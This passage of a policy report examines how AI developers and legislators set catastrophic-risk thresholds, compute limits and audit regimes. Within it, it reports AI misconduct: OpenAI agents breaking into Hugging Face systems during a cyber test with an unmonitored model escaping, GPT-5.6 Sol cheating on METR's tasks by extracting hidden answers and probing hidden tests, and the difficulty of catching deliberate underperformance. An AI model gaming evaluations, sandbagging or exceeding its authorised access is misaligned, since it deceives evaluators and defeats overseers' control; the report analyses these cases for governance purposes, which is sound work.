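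In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that earlier model, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release it but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on to get the right answer for Opus 5. This is one critic's forecast, and it doesn't show that the finding on Opus 5.5 was wrong. But a company can reach the right decision by a procedure that will fail on a harder case, and a published verdict tends to blur the difference between a right decision and a reliable procedure.

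### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were already in place. Anthropic summarised this in 2024 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy on 24 February. The new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.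 The second is when all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

Anthropic's reason is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

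Critics reply that the old pledge was written for this situation. A promise to stop is easy to keep while nobody is close behind, and the new version no longer applies when competition makes stopping hard. Every developer can also make Anthropic's argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a fourth, more careful one has a 1% chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is $1 - 0.98^3 \times 0.99$, or about 6.8%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 5.9%. The pause increases the total only if it raises the other three developers' risk to more than about 2.3% each. That could happen if, for example, they relied on the careful developer's safety research or became less careful once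 it paused. But Anthropic offers this claim about competitors' behaviour as a judgement, without measurements, and says that the situation had not yet arisen.

The rewrite also added a requirement that the board and the Trust both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk other developers already impose. Anthropic must now also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total risk is small.

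### Other changes to the companies' own rules

OpenAI had moved in a similar direction ten months earlier. Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium". That earlier limit applied to a model's risk with safeguards in place, so it would not necessarily have blocked Astra's release. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic now both have rules that depend on what competitors do, and a lapse by one could loosen the other's obligations.

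On 18 August 2026, while still deciding about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Much of the framework dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. During a cyber test in July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the breach and the evidence about Astra had made stronger safeguards more urgent.

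Those are good reasons to revise a rule, and the changes OpenAI described made its rules stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and that many research jobs were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move to each new stage, and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that wording leaves OpenAI free to decide which ones the group sees.

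Voluntary frameworks have therefore delayed products. Their weakness is the procedure for changing them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text, with a list of the changes, on or before the day it takes effect. Outsiders have had some influence. Anthropic says it clarified two points in April after readers found them unclear. But outsiders have no right to see a draft or receive an answer, whereas they have both rights when CDC proposes a change to the Select Agent list.

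Even finding the changes can be hard. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, thezvi warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the official list of changes because it was incomplete. A law requiring developers to publish a marked-up draft 30 days before weakening a threshold would place little burden on them, and they could still strengthen one immediately.

### What the law counts as systemic or catastrophic

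The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread widely. The definition gives no figures for deaths or damage, though the Act uses a training compute threshold to help decide which models are covered.

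The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. It lets them set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Each signatory must describe and justify its criteria, define measurable levels of risk, and allow a margin for error. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. The European Commission's AI Office receives the documents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines. The Commission could tell a company that its criteria are too lax, but the Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

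The two American state laws do give figures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators passed in 2025 set the casualty threshold at 100 or more people, but amendments in 2026 changed this to match California's.

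| Text | How large the harm must be | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Significant impact", with no figures | EU legislators |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The state legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California's, as amended | The state legislature |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI |
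| Anthropic's CB-2 | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Anthropic's board |

California's Department of Technology must review parts of SB 53 every year from 2027 and recommend changes. The review covers how the law defines the models and companies it applies to, including the compute and revenue thresholds, but not the number of deaths in its definition of catastrophic risk.

A model that could help someone kill 500 people would pose a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The companies handle such differences by keeping separate documents. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats, and addresses SB 53's definition elsewhere. This is lawful, but anyone who reads that a company found no catastrophic risk needs to know which definition it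 used.

California also lets developers decide which capabilities could lead to the harms its law defines. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. A court could therefore decide more easily whether the company followed its thresholds than whether following them would keep 50 people safe.

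Neither state specifies how likely the harm may be, beyond the words "foreseeable and material". In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency was higher than one in 5,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that frequency for a chemical plant from its design and from past accidents, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI model with any confidence. Even so, a stated limit would show developers how strong their evidence needs to be, and a company that could not produce such evidence would have to say so.

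### Who should define the danger?

The best argument for letting companies define dangerous capabilities is that they know the most about them. OpenAI tested Astra using unpublished laboratory data and versions of the model without the usual refusals. It also brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to work out how a future model might help an expert create a new pathogen. A regulator would need similar access and have to hire from the same small group of people.

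Expertise in what a model can do doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear. A virologist may be able to say whether a model has removed an obstacle to making a weapon, but has no special authority on whether better software justifies a one in 5,000 chance of 50 deaths.

Companies can also act faster. OpenAI released its first model with a High rating for cyberattacks in February 2026 and its first with a Critical rating in September, while New York's law, passed in 2025, had still not taken effect. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after reaching them. But companies can loosen standards just as quickly, as Anthropic could by raising the threshold for CB-2. Governments can also act quickly while remaining accountable. CDC's 2021 rule adding the modified coronaviruses to its list took effect at once, and the public commented afterwards.

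A company that judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a conflict of interest, because it may then have to delay a product, pay for more security or turn customers away. The pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes accept these consequences, so dismissing their frameworks as public relations would be unfair. But the pauses are poor evidence of what a company would do if a delay threatened its survival. The clauses about competitors suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered that case.

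Governments have conflicts of interest too. A state may want its own companies to stay ahead of a rival's, or may want the same capabilities for its armed forces. A new administration can drop its predecessor's rules, as happened with the 2024 framework for DNA. And a model released in California can harm people in Kenya, who can't vote for the California legislature or Congress.

Unlike a company's board, a legislature answers to some of the people at risk. Anthropic largely concedes the point. Its policy says that third parties should ideally govern all the leading developers, decide which of them must make a case for safety, and judge whether the case is adequate. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, so that developers do not gravitate to the most lenient one.

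Dalrymple and colleagues, in their proposal for AI systems with mathematical guarantees, said that society should set its risk criteria by collective deliberation. One way to do this is a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lot to resemble the population, let them question experts with differing views, and ask for their recommendations after several weekends of discussion. The members could not write a virology test, but they could say what probability of a disaster with 50 deaths is acceptable, whether developers must prove safety or regulators must prove danger, and which benefits would justify a higher risk.

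There are partial precedents for involving the public. British officials published their first figures for tolerable nuclear risk in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended publishing them for public comment. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The exercise showed that ordinary people can contribute to rules for AI, but it dealt with how a model should behave, not with catastrophic risk, and Anthropic decided how to use the answers.

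People's views on very small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is framed, so whoever chose an assembly's witnesses and wrote its briefing papers would have a lot of influence. Some of the evidence would also be too dangerous to show its members. OpenAI keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios from the public for that reason and shares them only with selected outsiders. The assembly would have to take part of the argument on trust, perhaps from experts its members had chosen.

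Specialists would then have to turn the assembly's limit into thresholds and pass marks. They would probably use methods much like OpenAI's survey of 14 experts, but they would be working to a limit that someone else had chosen. If they published their reasoning, other scientists could check whether a score of 0.600 on a test of virus design had any relation to a one in 5,000 chance of 50 deaths.

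## How are numerical limits for AI set, and what happens when the measure fails?

Testing every new AI model for catastrophic risks would cost too much, so legislators in Europe and the United States use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to pick out the models that deserve attention. The EU's limit is $10^{25}$ operations, while California, New York and Illinois use $10^{26}$, ten times as many. A model that exceeds the limit gets a closer look, as does a DNA order that meets the 50-letter minimum, but neither is necessarily dangerous.

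### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for basing limits on compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders, such as the firms that rent out computer chips, could check the amount without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high limit mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

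These are good reasons to use compute as a proxy for ability. The link between ability and danger is weaker, and Erben and colleagues call it "poorly understood".

### Who chose the numbers

The United States set its number first, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required AI developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. No publicly known model had reached that level, so the rule applied only to future systems. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a much lower limit of $10^{23}$, which one existing model appeared to exceed. State legislators kept the $10^{26}$ figure after President Trump revoked the order. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the number in the Illinois law matches the one in Biden's order.

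EU legislators agreed on a limit of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations of training compute in the final negotiations over the AI Act in December 2023. Erben and colleagues think the legislators probably aimed to cover models as capable as the best of the time. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about twice the limit.

| Law | Compute limit | Revenue limit for the heavier duties | Who can change the numbers |
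|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ | None | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California, SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $500 million a year | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $500 million a year | The legislature |

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU AI Act presumes that a model above its numerical limit has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can dispute this. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's SB 53 has no such procedure, so a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations or fewer isn't a "frontier model", whatever it can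 do.

### Revenue limits

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, puts some duties on every company that trains a frontier model, such as reporting serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same two limits in SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026.

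The revenue limit tests whether a company can afford to comply. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but a company with low revenue can be at the frontier. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, spend it on training and build the most capable model in the world, yet have only the lighter duties because it has no revenue until it sells something. The legislators saw part of this problem and wrote in their findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law.

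A limit on spending would cover the start-up. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as one that uses more than $10^{26}$ operations or costs more than $100 million in compute. This definition is better targeted, but chips keep getting cheaper, so $100 million buys more training every year.

### A model on either side of the line

For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, engineers usually estimate training compute as

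$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ counts only those.

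A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens, would use a total compute of $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.6 \times 10^{13}$, or $9.6 \times 10^{24}$, just under the EU's limit. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, just over it. The two versions would be almost identical in use. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.05, so the extra 6% of compute would reduce the error by about 0.3%.

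The developer could also estimate the total computation from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days. If they actually ran at 35%, the total in that time would be $8.75 \times 10^{24}$. Ordinary uncertainty about how busy the chips were is larger than the gap between the two versions of the model. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, so that regulators can investigate when they disagree.

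Every limit has borderline cases, so they are a weak argument against having one. A bigger problem is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

### Better algorithms and computation after training

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, though with wide uncertainty. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the larger version of the invented model with an eighth of the compute, about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The new model would be far below the EU's limit but as capable as the older model above it.

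Developers also improve models after the main training run. Under SB 53, the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at a task, count toward the total. Counted this way, the smaller version of the invented model would cross $10^{25}$ operations if its developer used another $5 \times 10^{23}$ on such training.

Computation done while people use a model doesn't count toward its training compute. Producing one token takes about $2N$ operations, here $2 \times 10^{11}$. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes $2 \times 10^{14}$, and a million tokens of step-by-step reasoning takes a thousand times as much. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the short one could not, but the model's training compute is the same. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason the link between compute and capability has weakened, and cite OpenAI's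 o1 as an example.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one, causes a similar problem. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the computation, unless the rule also counts the computation that produced the training material. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) lists distillation, efficiency and reinforcement learning as threats to the EU's limit.

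### Europe's search for a better measure

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit over time, because they reduce the compute needed to produce dangerous abilities. But Erben and colleagues also see reasons to raise it. Society may learn to defend itself against abilities that once seemed alarming, and regulators have limited staff to examine models. They recommended raising the limit to $10^{26}$, which they thought would exclude older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the authorities should review the limit twice a year.

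The higher limit might not last long. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, growth would offset a tenfold increase in the limit in about 18 months.

Another option in the study is a limit that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. That would keep the number of covered models manageable without a new decision each time. But if one company trained a model ten times as large as any before, the limit would rise tenfold, and existing models could drop out of the rules without becoming any safer. The choice depends on whether the aim is to watch the leading models or to cover everything above a certain level of ability, and the study leaves that to policymakers.

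A second outside study for the Joint Research Centre proposes measuring ability directly. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) run many models on a set of existing tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures how the models differ. Each model gets a single weighted score, which the regulator compares with the score of a reference model. Weak models could skip most of the tests.

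The weights come from statistics, but the limit depends on a reference model that somebody has to choose. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example and left the actual choice to the enforcement authority, to be based on "legal, policy and risk considerations". They also want the tests, the reference model and the limit updated every six months.

A third proposed measure is the number of people who use a model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that would treat this number as a key indicator. It suits harms that grow with use, such as mass manipulation, but is much less suitable for weapons, where one user may be enough to cause harm. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release.

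Outside experts produced all three, and the Commission has not adopted any of them. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the limit. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute limit but not work on the broader criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models were likely to pass $10^{25}$ within months. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July left the duties for the largest models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There is no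 sign that the Commission has changed the number since.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A limit based on tests should follow a model's ability more closely than one based on compute, but the result can depend heavily on how the tests are scored. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time.

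METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its success rate. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, because setting $t = h$ gives one half. The tasks take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A horizon of several weeks is therefore an extrapolation, and a few results on the longest tasks can move it a long way.

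METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR normally scores such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results under two other scoring rules. The last two columns apply invented legal limits of one and four working weeks.

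| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over a 40-hour limit? | Over a 160-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Discard the attempt | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes | Yes |

Given the same answers, a 40-hour rule would apply to the model under two of the scoring methods but not the third. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

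For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, with three honest successes, four honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count cheats as failures, 43% if they discard them and 60% if they count them as successes, so it exceeds 50% only in the last case.

Scoring an attempt as a failure when the model steals the answer seems reasonable because the model has not shown that it can do the work, but the score may be too low, since the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding these attempts, which seems neutral, left METR without data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes exaggerates the model's programming skill, but the ability to break into the testing software is close to what a regulator wants to know for a rule about cyberattacks.

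METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A law that set a time-horizon limit would therefore have to specify the instructions and the scoring rule. It would also have to specify which part of the confidence interval counts. If regulators had to be confident that a model's time horizon was below 20 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail even under METR's usual scoring, because its confidence interval extends to 40 hours.

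### Faulty tests and tests that are too easy

Faulty questions can undermine a test, as cheating can. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested including part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a law had set its limit at 90% on this test, a model that solved every problem properly might have scored below the limit, while one that had memorised the expected answers might have exceeded it.

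Tests also saturate, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. HumanEval, another of the suggested tests, has 164 programming problems. At a true success rate of 95%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a regulator could learn little from the difference between scores of 95% and 97%. Harder tests fix this, but they need a new limit, because 60% on the new test has no obvious relation to 95% on the old one.

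Companies usually want high scores to advertise, but if a test were part of the law, a developer near the legal limit would have a reason to want a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose safeguards against deliberate underperformance, though OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that such underperformance would be hard to catch. If the tests are public, developers can check for themselves whether the rules apply, but the questions may leak into training data. Private tests avoid that problem, but developers then have to trust the regulator's result.

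### Anthropic's doubling of research speed

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research raises a different problem because no set of questions measures it. One of the company's yardsticks is a sustained twofold acceleration of its own research, which it measures itself.

Whether a speedup counts as "twofold" depends on what the company measures. Suppose writing code takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes the coding five times faster. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.1, or 60%, of the time it used to, so it runs about 1.7 times as fast. Programmers asked about their own work could truthfully report a fivefold gain, although the research as a whole had not doubled in speed. The company must also estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, even though it may have hired more people and bought more chips in the meantime. Then it has to decide how many months count as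 "sustained", and requiring more months delays the warning.

Only Anthropic has the records needed to make these choices, so it is reasonable for the company to collect the data. But it should publish its method before the result matters, or it will be choosing between 1.7 and 5 when it already knows which figure would trigger new duties.

### Fixed numbers, adjustable numbers and expert judgement

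A number written into a statute is the clearest kind of limit. A developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, and California tells its Department of Technology to favour definitions that make this easy and that outsiders can verify. But a statutory number is slow to change, because the legislature would have to pass a bill to act on the department's advice. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above $10^{26}$ will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The slow process also offers some protection, because anyone who wants a looser limit has to win a public vote in the legislature.

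The EU's arrangement could be much faster, because the Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within a few months. But the Commission has kept a figure from 2023 while experts and governments have pressed it to act.

An adjustable limit also gives lobbyists a single official body to pressure. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher limit to ease the burden on their own companies. That reason is unrelated to how dangerous the models are, although Erben and colleagues recommended a higher limit for other reasons. Cohere, an AI developer, warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute limits could encourage developers to game the number and direct scrutiny at the wrong models. Both points are fair, but Cohere has an obvious interest in the outcome. The Commission could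 make pressure easier to detect by publishing, with any change to the limit, how many models the change would exempt and what evidence shows that they are safe.

Expert judgement can deal with cases that no formula anticipates. METR relied on it after rejecting its own three figures. It looked at other test scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but a developer could not have predicted it from a published rule, and part of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging. The EU's scientific panel can also use its judgement to flag a model below the compute limit. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported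 that the Commission would depend on such alerts until its full powers began in August 2026.

Compute limits seem best used to decide who must notify a regulator and submit a model for testing. A low limit does little damage there, since the developer of a harmless model above it faces only some paperwork and a few tests. Experts could then decide which models need the heavier duties, using test results scored by rules they had published beforehand. They would still need the power to call in a model from below the limit, because a compute limit is most likely to miss a dangerous model that was trained with little compute.

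## Who checks AI developers, and who chooses the checkers?

A threshold does little good unless somebody outside the company can find out whether the company kept to it. That requires one body to write the standard and a second to accredit the auditors, which means deciding who is competent and independent enough to do the work. An auditor must then examine the company, and somebody with authority must act on the result.

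The United States keeps these jobs fairly separate in financial auditing. A private board writes the accounting standards. Congress created a second board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to register and inspect auditors. An accounting firm checks the books, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company that misstates its profits. But the company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Most arrangements for checking AI developers in 2026 have the same weakness, and several also let the developer do some of the other jobs.

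| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who approves the checker | Who checks | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors propose their own methods | A state agency | Private auditors, if a developer hires one | No particular official; courts may consider an audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The legislature, with thresholds left to the developer | Nobody | A private auditor the developer hires | The state attorney general |
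| White House accord | The companies | Nobody | An auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's board |
| Embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | The company | Non-profits and consultancies | The company |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU law and a voluntary code, with risk criteria left to the developer | The Commission, for experts it appoints | The AI Office or those experts | The Commission |
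| UK and US testing institutes | Each institute, for its own tests | Nobody | Government staff | The developer |

### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), creates a class of auditor called an independent verification organisation. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming one and a procedure for revoking that status. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency judges whether they have the expertise to assess an AI model's risks. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

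Developers do not have to hire any of these organisations. A press release from the bill's author, California State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill started out much stronger. Early versions would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw the certificates. A developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as a defence. Legislators first weakened that defence to a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut, and then removed it. They also considered and dropped a new state commission. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it.

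Removing the legal protection was probably wise, because a developer that could gain protection from lawsuits by hiring a certifier of its choice would have had a strong incentive to pick a lenient one. But the protection was also the main reason to hire a certifier, and the legislators did not replace it.

They also changed the definition of an audit. One draft defined it as checking whether a model "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" in state law. The final definition covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models without assessing whether a model is dangerous.

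The second law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells or conducts such audits to register with the state from January 2029. A registered auditor may not review its own work, have a business interest that would impair its independence, or assign someone who worked on the same matter for the developer in the past 12 months. The enacted law also forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the audited company while they are working on the audit, but they may take one as soon as it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

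The public may learn little from either law. A registered auditor gives its report to the company it audited, which need not publish it. Verification organisations report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on their findings. AB 1405 does require every audit report to list what the auditor could not examine, which is very useful.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

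Illinois is the only state whose AI law requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has met its duties and to assess its internal controls. The audit requirement begins in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

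Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", although no state body decides who has it. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

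The developer may forbid the auditor from taking notes or making copies, and may require it to read documents on the premises. These restrictions protect secrets that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal, but they also make it harder for the auditor to defend its conclusions if the developer disputes them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and must explain them in general terms. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy, so state officials have no clear right to see more than the public does unless the state sues.

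The auditor checks a developer largely against a framework the developer wrote, so a developer that set its capability thresholds far too high could still pass. The auditor may recommend better ways to comply, but the Act doesn't require the developer to adopt them.

If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The emergency management agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its ownership and contacts, or for leaving false information in it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The reaction of customers, investors and insurers to a critical audit would probably hurt a developer more than these fines, so the redactions matter more.

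Other legislators are considering the accreditation step that Illinois left out. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, but the developers would still hire their auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

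### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary agreement on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

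The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company itself decides what is intended. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet to agree on standards. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four promises is to publish the auditor's findings.

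The accord had no dates for its first two months. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January.

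The auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, and they may well end up helping to write them. Their help could improve the standards, but they would then be judging controls they had helped to design, which California's AB 1405 forbids.

The accord's supporters can fairly say that it got six rivals to accept outside audits within weeks, while Illinois will not require one until 2028. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline falls around 1 February 2027, too soon for the auditors to have found much.

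### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually had a few weeks to examine a nearly finished model. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting evaluators work inside AI companies, with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

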